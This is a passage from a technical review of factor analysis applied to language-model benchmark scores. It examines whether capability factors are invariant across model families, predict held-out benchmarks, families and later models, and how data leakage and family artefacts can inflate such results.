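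They suggest that instruction following helps on mathematical tasks because these require the right answer format. They acknowledge that some of the gain on MATH may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. The link would then partly reflect how answers are scored, much as in the format example of DIF.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The factor model assumes that scores rise in a straight line with capability. Three linear factors reproduce four of the benchmarks almost perfectly, but fit GPQA and MuSR poorly. If the true relationship is curved, loadings could look different between families when they are the same. On an S-shaped curve, the slope at a score of 50% is almost three times the slope at 10%, so a benchmark would seem to depend less on ability in a weak family than in a strong one. This might help explain why some of the smallest base models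 differ from the others.

The shared table of loadings and the causal model's good fit are both partly a result of how the base models were selected. Jin and colleagues started with eight, kept the five whose factor spaces agreed, and then dropped Qwen2-7B because the fit was better without it. For the remaining four, the measure of how far the influences are from being independent was 0.04, where 0 means the causal model holds exactly.

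A harder test is whether the results apply to other base models. Jin and colleagues used the four chosen base models to fit equations relating the general factor to BBH scores and the instruction factor to IFEval scores, then used those equations to predict scores for the others. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and a negative R² means that predicting the average score every time would have been more accurate.

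| Base model | Distance from the four chosen | R², general factor | R², instruction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.22–0.26 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23–0.27 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31–0.36 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.20–0.30 | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.28–0.33 | −0.20 | −1.18 |

The equations fail badly for the smallest models. They work best for Llama-2-7B, even though its factor space is far from the other four, so the distance between factor spaces is a poor predictor of whether these relationships hold.

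The causal order is also fragile. Jin and colleagues added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose factor spaces are almost identical to those of the original four. The first factor then changed from general problem solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained, though it was weaker for the Llama models. When they applied the method to mathematics subjects in MMLU, it placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics in the causal order, which they call counterintuitive.

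Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a causal link between every pair of factors. It therefore can't account for some simpler explanations. For example, a careful fine-tuning team may collect both good instruction data and good mathematics data, which would make the two skills correlate without either affecting the other. A strength of their comparison within base models is that it holds pretraining constant. However, the evidence for the causal order is much weaker than the evidence that derivatives of different base models can have different patterns of scores.

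### Adding human test-takers

People and AI models differ more than any two model families do. Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI but close to chance on graduate-level science questions like those in GPQA. Many AI models do better on the science questions than on the puzzles, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both groups.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, and replaced the single capability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering benchmarks). AI models lead on scientific knowledge, while human experts lead on fluid intelligence.

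The finding of four axes depends heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced the same axes only with two added assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases tend to improve on older ones. With three axes, the runs still differed. The extension also gives each benchmark the same loadings for people and AI models, so it assumes metric invariance between them rather than testing it.

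Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a test designed for people measures the same thing in a language model. They gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its factor loadings with those from 470 people. The statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loads at 0.60 on open-mindedness for people but 0.25 for GPT-4, so open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variance in people's answers to that statement and about 6% in GPT-4's. The comparison is rough, because the human answers vary between people while GPT-4's vary between runs of one model. The researchers themselves say that treating a model as a population is disputable.

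They extend the argument to comparisons between AI models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a gain of ten percentage points adds about 176 correct answers in law and about 30 in chemistry. A model fine-tuned on law would gain a lot in total score, but few people would say its general intelligence had risen.

Researchers can formally test whether loadings are equal across models when each model provides many rows of data. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four language models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire in the role of particular people. For every pair of models, 16 to 22 of the 44 loadings differed significantly. In that study, however, each row was a simulated person, and benchmark scores provide only one row per model.

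### A test across languages that could be copied for families

Translated benchmarks offer a closer precedent, since they raise the same question of whether a test item works alike in different groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on MMLU questions in seven. For every language, they separately estimated

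P(correct) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

where b is a question's difficulty, a is its sharpness, usually called discrimination, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Difficulty plays a role similar to an intercept, and discrimination is similar to a loading. They measured agreement between languages on a scale from 0, for none, to 1, for identical rankings of the questions.

| | Mathematics | MMLU, by subject area |
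|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17–0.28 |

Questions that are hard in one language tend to be hard in others, but the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones often differ between languages. Noise probably isn't the main reason, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves within a language, the two halves gave similar estimates of how well each question separates models. If these estimates also differed between model families, metric invariance would fail even if the same questions were hard for every family.

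Dhar and colleagues also tested individual questions for DIF, comparing each language with English. They put both languages on one scale using anchors, the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than its English version, correcting for multiple tests. On average, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU questions showed significant DIF. For MMLU in Swahili, the figure was 69%. These results depend on the anchors being fair. They also cover only difficulty, because discrimination was too unstable to provide any anchors.

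An analyst could follow the same steps with model families in place of languages: estimate the questions' properties in each family, choose anchors, align the scales and test the remaining questions. Comparing families would be harder because each contains different models. The same models answered the questions in every language, so differences between languages couldn't come from having tested different models. A question may appear to discriminate poorly in one family just because that family's models are all too strong or too weak for it, so the analyst would have to compare families over the range of ability they share. Dhar and colleagues also had about 100 models for each language, and few base models have that many derivatives. Even the 332 entries based on Qwen2.5-14B are far from independent.

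## Does the factor predict benchmarks left out of the analysis?

If a factor reflects a skill, a model's position on it should help predict the model's score on a benchmark that wasn't used to estimate the factor. A factor that only fits the noise in one set of benchmarks should fail this test. Capability factors mostly pass, but the strength of that evidence depends on which benchmarks the researchers left out.

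### Leaving out cells, benchmarks or blocks

The easiest version of this test is to hide scattered scores and predict them from the rest. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores and estimated them from the remaining scores, using an average level for each model and benchmark plus two further dimensions. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for always guessing the benchmark's average.

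This test is easy because other models' scores on the same benchmark remain in the table and help to estimate its loadings. The table may also include the model's own score on a close variant of the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one version of most benchmarks for this reason, but they kept several years of the same mathematics contests.

A harder test removes a whole benchmark, so that its scores can't influence the factors. The analyst still needs some models' scores on it to learn how it depends on the factors. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicted scores on each of four benchmarks from models' scores on 13 or 14 others. With one model to learn from, the average error was 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. With 64 or 128 models, it was 4 to 10 points.

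The hardest test leaves out a whole block of similar benchmarks. Suppose a general factor accounts for 64% of the variance in each of four coding benchmarks, and a coding skill that no other benchmark in the battery measures accounts for another 25%. If we leave out one coding benchmark, the other three still carry information about that skill, so a good method could explain up to 89% of the variance in the omitted one. If we leave out all four, no remaining benchmark reflects the skill, and the maximum falls to 64%. The size of the drop measures how much the four benchmarks have in common beyond the general factor.

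Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how well scores on a target benchmark can be predicted when related benchmarks are hidden. Hiding every benchmark in the target's category, such as mathematics, did not detectably increase the prediction error, but hiding every benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target clearly increased it. Hiding benchmarks by subject can therefore leave the most informative ones in place. Some of these high correlations are accidents of small samples, though. GDPval, which tests professional work, correlates at 0.99 with a test of web searching, but only five models had scores on both.

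### Leaving out one benchmark, step by step

Zhu used the middle version of the test, as Kearns did with 19 subtasks. The targets were the battery's four benchmarks of paid professional work, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks. Zhu used the following procedure to test whether factors predict one of them, such as GDPval.

1. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups. Set one group aside for testing and use the other four for training.
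2. Remove the GDPval column from the table.
3. Using only the training models, standardise the other eleven benchmarks, estimate the factors, and calculate the weights that turn benchmark scores into factor scores.
4. Apply the same means, standard deviations and weights to the test models.
5. Use the training models to fit an equation that predicts GDPval from the factor scores, then apply it to the test models and record the errors.
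6. Repeat until every group has been the test group once.
7. Do all of this again with a plain average of the eleven standardised scores in place of the factors.

The last step matters because almost any summary of a strong positive manifold will predict a new benchmark fairly well. The useful comparison is

ΔMSE = MSE(plain average) − MSE(factors)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A positive value means that the factors predicted better. The scores are standardised, so guessing the mean every time would give an error of about 1.

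### How the answer can leak in

Running one factor analysis on the whole table and splitting the models afterwards produces factor scores that are partly calculated from the benchmark they are meant to predict. In the earlier example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the second and third benchmarks together can explain at most 59% of the variance in the first. A factor score estimated from all three benchmarks appears to explain 93%, because it gives the first benchmark the most weight and so largely uses that benchmark to predict itself.

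If the analyst removes the benchmark's column but estimates the factors from all 96 configurations, a subtler leak remains, because the test models' scores help determine the means and weights that are later applied to them. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that such steps can bias the estimated error, making a method look better or worse than it is, even though they don't use the scores being predicted. Of 20 articles in *Science* that tested predictions on held-out data, seven had processed the whole dataset before splitting it.

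The correct procedure can go wrong when data are sparse. In one test in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), a benchmark had only two scores from which to calculate a mean and standard deviation. One left-out model scored 15 standard deviations above that mean, and this single score greatly increased one method's error.

Predictions can also draw on information from outside the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it wasn't. Its training data probably included information about some of them.

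### Zhu's two tests of the economic benchmarks

Zhu asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something that general benchmark performance doesn't, and set the criteria for two tests in advance.

The structural test checked whether the four economic benchmarks had a factor of their own. To pass, all four had to load at least 0.40 on a factor kept by parallel analysis, and more strongly on that factor than on any other. Zhu ran the test after subtracting the time trend. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed.

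The predictive test used the procedure above with three factors, although no rule for counting factors had selected that number. The equation came from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that limits overfitting by keeping the coefficients small. The table shows each economic benchmark's loading on the first of three factors, again after subtracting the time trend, and how much the error fell when factors replaced the plain average.

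| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Reduction in error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Paid professional tasks | 0.84 | 0.026 (0.010 to 0.044) |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 1.01 | 0.028 (0.001 to 0.056) |
| τ³-Banking | Multi-step banking requests | 0.54 | 0.056 (0.008 to 0.103) |
| τ²-Bench | Helping simulated users with software tools | 0.50 | 0.038 (−0.011 to 0.086) |
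| All four | | | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) |

(A loading can exceed 1 when factors correlate, as these do.)

Zhu counts the predictive test as passed, but the three factors improved only slightly on the plain average. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variance in the economic benchmarks. The plain average explained 77.1%, and the three factors raised this to 80.8%. The interval for this 3.7-point improvement excludes zero.

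Part of the gain could arise even if there were only one factor. A plain average weights every benchmark equally, while a good estimate of a factor gives more weight to benchmarks that load highly on it. Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. The plain average of the last three explains 60.3% of the variance in the first. The best weighted average explains 62.2%, a gain of about 2 percentage points without any second skill.

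It would be fairer to compare the three factors with the score from a one-factor solution. Zhu tested the first of the three factors alone, and it explained only 11% of the variance. That result is probably weak evidence about a general factor, because Zhu's scoring formula removes most of what each factor shares with the other two. Changing the number of factors gives better evidence for extra dimensions. The reduction in error was 0.021 with two factors, 0.037 with three, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. If the battery had only one dimension, better weighting could explain a gain with two factors, but we wouldn't expect four factors to reduce error much more than two.

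The result also depends on the prediction method. Elastic net, another linear method, gave a reduction of 0.036. Two other methods use decision trees, which split models into groups at cutoffs and predict an average for each group. With these methods, the factors did worse than the plain average on all four benchmarks. The differences were −0.23 for random forests and −0.18 for gradient boosting, several times larger than the gain with ridge regression.

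This reversal is weaker evidence against the factors than its size suggests. Both tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even when predicting from the plain average. They also need many cutoffs to approximate a weighted sum of three factor scores, and each was trained on fewer than 80 models. However, Zhu hadn't specified a prediction method in the plan and later chose ridge regression for the main result because it had the lowest error. Zhu did report the results for all four methods.

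Even with linear methods, the improvement is not specific to economic work. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and error across all eight fell by an average of 0.048, slightly more than for the economic ones. The factors seem to capture differences between models that a plain average misses throughout the battery. AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge that penalises made-up answers, has a loading of 0.69 on the factor in the table, higher than the loadings of two of the economic benchmarks.

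Zhu never withheld all four economic benchmarks at once, which he or she acknowledges would have been a sharper test, so the predictors of each target still included closely related benchmarks. τ²-Bench helped to predict τ³-Banking, which comes from the same series. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu classed as scientific coding, helped to predict Terminal-Bench v2.1. Three factors can give a closely related benchmark more weight than a plain average of eleven benchmarks does, so some of the gain may come from near-duplicates. Withholding the four economic benchmarks together with Terminal-Bench Hard would test this.

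### Why the two tests can disagree

The first factor in Zhu's data is so strong that a second could hardly pass parallel analysis. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) calls this effect shadowing. The random tables have as much total variance as the real one, including the variance from the first factor. In the random tables, that variance is spread across all the eigenvalues, which raises the threshold for the second factor. Dobriban and Owen give students' overall ability in educational testing as a typical example of such a strong factor. They recommend estimating the first factor and subtracting it from the data before looking for another.

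In simulations from *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), parallel analysis missed the weaker of two real factors only when the other was more than about four times as strong. One version found both factors in 61% of runs when the weaker was 22.5% as strong as the other, and in every run when it was at least 30% as strong.

*Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes another correction, which compares the second eigenvalue with its value in simulated data that contain one factor instead of none. In Zhu's battery, the second eigenvalue before the date adjustment is 0.91, far below the ordinary threshold of 1.57. The correction could lower that threshold to about 0.4, which the second eigenvalue would rarely exceed if all twelve benchmarks loaded equally on a single factor as strong as the observed one. A second factor could explain why the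 observed value is higher, but so could a single benchmark that hardly depended on the general factor.

The predictive test can detect smaller effects than the structural test because it compares two predictions for the same model on the same benchmark. Whatever makes that model hard to predict affects both errors and largely cancels out, so a small advantage that recurs across 96 configurations can be clearly different from zero. The predictive test is also easier to pass, since the factors only have to improve the predictions, whereas the structural test required the economic benchmarks to form a separate group.

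### Is a new benchmark redundant?

Zhu recommends that anyone who creates a benchmark run both tests on it. The benchmark passes the structural test if it separates from the general factor in the date-adjusted scores. It passes the predictive test if several factors predict its scores better than a plain average does, with an interval for the improvement that excludes zero. Zhu advises using a linear method for the prediction and also reporting the results of tree methods.

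| Structural test | Predictive test | Zhu's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | The benchmark adds a construct |
| Failed | Passed | It shares something with the battery beyond the general index, but forms no factor of its own |
| Failed | Failed | It measures general progress again |

The last interpretation doesn't always follow. Suppose someone builds the first good benchmark for a skill that no existing benchmark requires. It can't form a factor with the others, and the existing factors can't predict it, so it fails both tests even though it measures something new. Zhu accepts that a benchmark needs some outside criterion when nothing else in the battery measures the same skill. A simple safeguard is to report how much of the benchmark's variance the plain average explains. If it explains 80%, "general progress again" is a reasonable interpretation, but if it explains 5%,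 the benchmark measures either something new or mostly noise.

Maimon and colleagues more directly treat a benchmark's predictability as a sign that it is redundant. They left out each of their 44 benchmarks in turn and estimated eight factors from the other 43. They then picked 12 models that were as different as possible and used their scores on the left-out benchmark to estimate its loadings on the eight factors. From these loadings they predicted the scores of the other 48 models. For benchmarks that resembled others in the set, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), the predicted and actual scores correlated at more than 0.85 on average. Errors were larger for benchmarks that had few similar benchmarks in the set, such as bAbI.

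Twelve scores are few for estimating eight loadings, so this is a good practical result for someone who wants to avoid testing 48 models, but it is weaker evidence for eight separate skills. A correlation of 0.85 means that the predictions account for about 72% of the variance, and a plain average explained 77% in Zhu's data. The two batteries differ too much to compare these figures directly, but Zhu's result shows that one dimension could be enough for predictions this accurate.

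Maimon and colleagues also score each benchmark from −1 (redundant) to +1 (novel) by averaging several checks. A benchmark counts as redundant if its correlation with another benchmark is above 0.90, if a regression on the others explains more than 80% of its variance, or if adding it rotates the factors by less than 15 degrees. It counts as novel if the factors reproduce its scores poorly. Tests of film-review sentiment were rated redundant, while GPQA and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, were rated novel.

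Two of these checks barely distinguish between benchmarks. Removing any single benchmark rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees, so the 15-degree rule would class all 44 as redundant. A regression with 43 predictors, fitted and tested on the same 60 models, would explain about 73% of the variance even if every score were random, which is close to the 80% threshold. Testing it on models left out of the fitting avoids this problem.

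A benchmark can also get a high novelty score because it has mislabelled questions or very few items, which make its scores hard to predict. Before calling a benchmark novel, an analyst should check that models' scores on one half of the questions agree with their scores on the other half.

A benchmark whose scores can be predicted from other benchmarks can still be useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running it can show where a model fails, or whether the model was trained on the test data.

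### Family traits also predict new benchmarks

If a factor predicts benchmarks left out of the analysis, it isn't only noise in the benchmarks used to estimate it. It could still be an artefact rather than a skill, because an artefact that also affects the left-out benchmarks will predict them.

In the earlier example, two families of models averaged 50 and 70 on each benchmark, and scores inside each family were unrelated. With twelve such benchmarks, the plain average of eleven would explain about 78% of the variance in the twelfth, because it would indicate which family each model belongs to. That is almost the same percentage as in Zhu's data. Shared training data can have a similar effect. If half of the models had trained on a corpus that helped on all twelve benchmarks, as in the example with correlations of 0.5, the average of eleven would explain about 46% of the variance in the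 twelfth.

Family differences can even make several factors predict a left-out benchmark better than a single index does. In the earlier example of 96 models in six families, where the benchmarks had no skill in common, a plain average of eleven benchmarks would explain roughly 13% of the variance in the twelfth, while three factors would typically explain more than 40%. The three factors identify a model's family more precisely than the average does. The prediction equation is fitted to other models from the same families, so it can reflect how each family did on the left-out benchmark.

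Zhu's five groups had this weakness, since Zhu didn't keep families together when dividing the configurations. Zhu also repeated the test with one row per base model, and the error fell by 0.038, nearly the same amount as before. Using one row per base model stops two settings of one model from appearing on both sides of the split, but different models from the same developer can still appear on both sides.

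An analyst can make the test more demanding by leaving out a benchmark that the suspected artefact is unlikely to affect. If the suspected artefact is practice with multiple-choice questions, for example, the benchmark left out should require written answers. This may not be enough to rule out differences between model families, because a developer's choices can affect scores in any format. The analyst would also have to leave out whole families of models.

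## Does the factor predict model families and later models left out of the analysis?

Unlike leaving out benchmarks, leaving out a model's whole family can show whether a prediction works only because the analyst fitted it to the model's relatives.

In the earlier example, two families average 50 and 70 on both mathematics and reading, and the two scores are uncorrelated within each family. When an equation predicting mathematics from reading is fitted to both families, reading scores explain 64% of the variance in mathematics scores. An equation fitted to the weaker family alone predicts about 50 for every model, because the scores are uncorrelated within that family. Its predictions for the stronger family are 20 points too low on average. If a skill had linked the two benchmarks in the same way in both families, the better readers in the weaker family would also have been better at mathematics,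 and the equation would have worked for the stronger family too.

### Deciding which models to withhold

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, withheld one model family at a time from eleven score matrices. Some matrices list each model's developer, which Smola used as the family label. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Smola searched model names for base models such as Llama or Qwen. Models with no recognisable base model in their names always stayed in the training data, so a Llama fine-tune with an unrelated name remained there even when Smola withheld the Llama family. Smola warns that the MMLU results therefore understate how much worse predictions are for a new family.

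Even one such model can change the result. Suppose the training data in the example contain ten models from the weaker family and one unlabelled fine-tune from the stronger family, which scores 70 on both benchmarks. That single model tilts the fitted line, so that a reading score of 70 predicts about 63 in mathematics. The error for the stronger family falls from 20 points to about 7.

For a stricter split, the analyst would leave models of unknown origin out of the training data, or assign them to families by comparing their outputs. When withholding a family, the analyst should also remove any merged model that has a parent in that family. Withholding a large family shrinks the training data, so the analyst should repeat the test with the same number of models removed at random.

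Splitting models by release date tests whether relationships among older models still hold for newer ones. Smola removed mathematics tasks whose scoring had changed over time and new entries that duplicated old ones. For Epoch AI's data, Smola also removed benchmarks released after the cutoff date, since nobody could have used them then. A split by date doesn't hold out whole families, because older Qwen models, for example, can stay in the training data when the analyst tests newer ones. To test the factor on later models and unseen families at once, the analyst would also have to remove each new model's older relatives.

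### Observational scaling laws

Ordinary scaling laws describe how performance improves as a developer trains larger models in one family with more computation. A family rarely has more than five sizes, which is too few for reliable forecasts. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined the standard benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variance in these scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%.

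Their forecasts use two equations:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

E = h σ(βᵀS + α)

S lists a model's positions on the three components, and C is the computation used to train it, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²². θ_f and ν_f are specific to model family f and describe how efficiently it turns computation into capability. E is the error rate on a new task, β contains the component weights, α is a constant, and h is the highest possible error rate, which can be below 1 because models sometimes guess correctly.

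The second equation uses the same values for every family, so it in effect assumes scalar invariance, meaning that two models with the same S should do equally well on the task even if they come from different families. The first equation fitted well within families, where the logarithm of computation explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component.

Ruan and colleagues tested the second equation by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, then predicting the scores of the other 30. They used four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent because performance seemed to jump at a certain scale. The components predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than training computation did. One reason is that a single curve for computation doesn't account for differences in efficiency between model families.

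They also predicted how well models would work as agents, withholding the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks. The predictions were accurate, but the test covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

These splits separate weaker models from stronger ones, but the same family can appear on both sides. For example, Llama-2-7B was in the training data when Ruan and colleagues predicted Llama-2-70B. A successful prediction therefore shows that the relationship extends to larger models, but gives less evidence that it would hold for a family with no members in the data.

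In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations and promised to check them on future models. By September they had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B, and they report that the predictions remained accurate. Because they had fixed the equations in advance, they could not adjust them to fit the new results. But the inputs included the new models' own benchmark scores, so the check tested whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks, not whether the equations can forecast how capable future models will be. The original data also included older models from some of the same families.

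Two later studies compared the method with others on different data, but neither withheld whole model families. Kearns's comparison was inconclusive. On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection of published scores, the method had a median error of 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for their own method. They don't conclude that the older method is worse in general, because it needs nearly complete scores and 77% of theirs are missing. They also consider it better suited to predicting strong models' scores from those of weak ones.

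### BenchPress and models without a close neighbour

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their score matrix as having two effective dimensions, because a standard method for filling in missing scores had the lowest error on hidden scores when it used two. The complete parts of the matrix are small, but they are consistent with this. Two components account for 98% of the variance among 42 models on four benchmarks, and 96% among six models on 13. Their own method, BenchPress, uses three numbers for each model, an average level and a value for each of the two dimensions.

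All 133 benchmarks load on the first dimension with the same sign. The second has coding and long documents at one end, and web search and competition mathematics at the other. Four of the five models nearest the coding end are Claude models, so the second dimension could partly reflect Anthropic's training choices. The same may be true of Burnham's "Claudiness".

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each model, they revealed a few of its scores and predicted the rest using only models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

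The last figure overstates the accuracy of the predictions because it includes the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so when ten of them are given zero error, the median is the smallest of the other eleven errors. This would explain its reported error of 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so the zeros matter less, and its error fell only from 9.1 to 5.7 points.

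BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's scores unless the score matrix contains another model with a similar pattern of scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and also removed every other model whose scores correlated with its own at 0.95 or more, the predictions became significantly worse. Predictions for the newest third of the models were also worse when the training data came from the oldest third instead of the middle third.

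This dependence makes it less clear that the two dimensions are skills. If two skills determined every model's scores in the same way, a few scores should be enough to place a new model, even if no similar model existed. The need for a similar model suggests that some of the accuracy comes from resemblance between particular models. A simpler possible cause is that removing the most similar models leaves less data for estimating how the benchmarks are related.

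Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed all other models from the same developer, which is closer to a family test. The increase in error did not reach their threshold for significance (p < 0.01), and they conclude that BenchPress relies on similar score patterns, not on who made the model. But the p-value was 0.011 for percentage errors and 0.094 for errors in points, which is too close to the threshold to rule out an effect from related models. BenchPress also still had half of the predicted model's own scores, which made related models less necessary.

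### Two rows for every model

An analysis can include the same model more than once, and those entries are even more closely related than models from one family. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 54 benchmarks. They ran each model with two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task), giving 16 configurations. A single factor explained most of the variation in the scores.

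The choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. If an analyst hid one score from this table and tried to predict it, the same model's score on the same benchmark with the other harness would usually be a good guess, so a small prediction error would mostly show that the harness makes little difference. Removing both of a model's rows would be a better test, but would still leave other models from the same company. Removing all of a company's models would leave models from only two companies to base the prediction on.

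### Results with whole families withheld

Smola's tests come closest to answering the question. For each matrix, the method picks five benchmarks that correlate well with the others and predicts the remaining scores from those five by linear regression. This tests whether the correlations that factors summarise carry over to a new family, although the method doesn't extract factors. These are the results for seven of the eleven matrices. Here R² compares the prediction errors with the errors from guessing the training models' average.

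| Score matrix | Families withheld in turn | R², random split | R², family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 8 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard sub-tasks | 9 | 0.736 | 0.726 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 10 | 0.767 | 0.621 |
| Epoch AI's benchmarks | 11 | 0.475 | 0.369 |
| HELM Lite | 6 | 0.719 | 0.382 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 9 | 0.614 | 0.663 |
| Early version of the BenchPress matrix | 6 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

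Accuracy fell for eight of the eleven matrices. It barely changed for MMLU, where every column is a subject in the same multiple-choice exam, and fell by almost half for HELM Lite. It improved for the pooled leaderboards, but Smola gives no intervals for these differences, and the two columns average over models in different ways. The BenchPress data can't show a drop in accuracy because too few models share scores to estimate the correlations well, so prediction fails even on the random split.

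Averages also hide large differences between families. Among the text-embedding models, R² was 0.868 for those from Minish Lab and 0.318 for those from Jina AI. The five chosen benchmarks hardly changed when Smola withheld a family, so the low R² values come from differences between the models.

R² can exaggerate such contrasts. Suppose a new family scores two standard deviations below average on every benchmark, and its members differ from one another by only half a standard deviation. A method that predicts the family's average for every member would have an R² of 0.94, even though it does not distinguish better members from worse ones. The same errors would give an R² of 0 for a family whose average equals the overall average.

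For the splits by date, Smola corrected for this by measuring errors against the new models' own average. On HELM Lite, 30 older models predicted 61 newer ones with an R² of 0.718, slightly better than in random splits of the same size. After the correction, the R² was 0.371, about 0.31 lower than in the random splits. With Epoch AI's data split at January 2025, the correction lowered the R² from 0.635 to −0.963. The predictions reflected the newer models' overall improvement, but they matched individual models' scores less accurately than the new models' own average would have. The family results in the table don't include this correction.

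In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found that withholding a family barely increased the prediction error, but their task was easier. They predicted a model's total score on a benchmark from its answers to 10% of that benchmark's questions, using 30 other models to learn how the questions relate to the total. They withheld the Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama and 01.AI models in turn. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points. For the last column, they trained on the weaker half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%.

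| Method | Random split | Family withheld | Strongest models withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions with quadratic regression | 1.90 | 1.92 | 11.36 |
| Item response theory | 2.33 | 2.61 | 4.28 |
| Clusters of similar questions | 4.54 | 5.43 | 11.69 |
| Plain average of random questions | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.82 |

(The last column covers seven benchmarks and the others six.)

The plain average uses no data from other models, so its error can change only if the test models or questions change. Its error was slightly lower for the withheld families, which suggests that these models were a little easier to predict. The error of 1.92 may therefore hide a small loss of accuracy from withholding families, and its 95% interval of about ±0.18 does not rule one out. More importantly, questions from one benchmark share a format, a subject and a scoring method, so success in predicting their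 total is weak evidence that a factor connects different benchmarks in a new family.

### What a drop in accuracy means

As the last column shows, the best method's error became six times as large when the test models were stronger than any in the training data, while withholding a family had almost no effect. Bowyer and colleagues warn that a much stronger model may answer all the selected questions correctly, so its answers no longer indicate its total score. If a new family is much stronger than the training models, large errors therefore don't show that the factor was false. The analyst can check by testing only the family members whose scores overlap with the training models' scores, or by withholding, for comparison, unrelated models that are as strong as the new family.

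A new family may also have an unusual profile, perhaps because its developer concentrated on coding. We would then expect large errors on a few benchmarks, small errors on the rest, and accurate predictions for most other families. An unusual profile might explain the contrast between Minish Lab and Jina AI, but checking this would require the errors on each benchmark, not just R². Such a profile wouldn't rule out a general factor, but it would show that one factor isn't enough to describe the new family.

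A factor created by differences between families should fail more widely. In the example of six families whose benchmarks have no skill in common, an equation fitted to five families would reflect coincidences among their averages. Nothing would make the sixth family share those coincidences, so the predictions would on average be worse than guessing the mean, whichever family the analyst withheld. They would also fail to show which models in that family score higher than others. The analyst can check this by subtracting the withheld family's average from both the predicted and actual scores and seeing whether they still correlate.

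A factor that passes the test does not depend on the particular families in the training data, but it may still reflect only model size, which affects scores in every family. In Ruan and colleagues' data, training computation explained over 90% of the variance in the first component within families, so the component can add little to predictions based on computation alone. A more demanding test would be to withhold a family and check whether the factor predicts differences in scores between members trained with similar amounts of computation.

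## Is a stable factor that predicts well also a cause of performance?

A capability factor can recur in new models and predict scores on new benchmarks without causing those scores. Psychologists have known for over a century that many separate abilities can produce the same correlations as one general ability. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to alter something inside a model and see which scores change.

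### Thomson's sampling model

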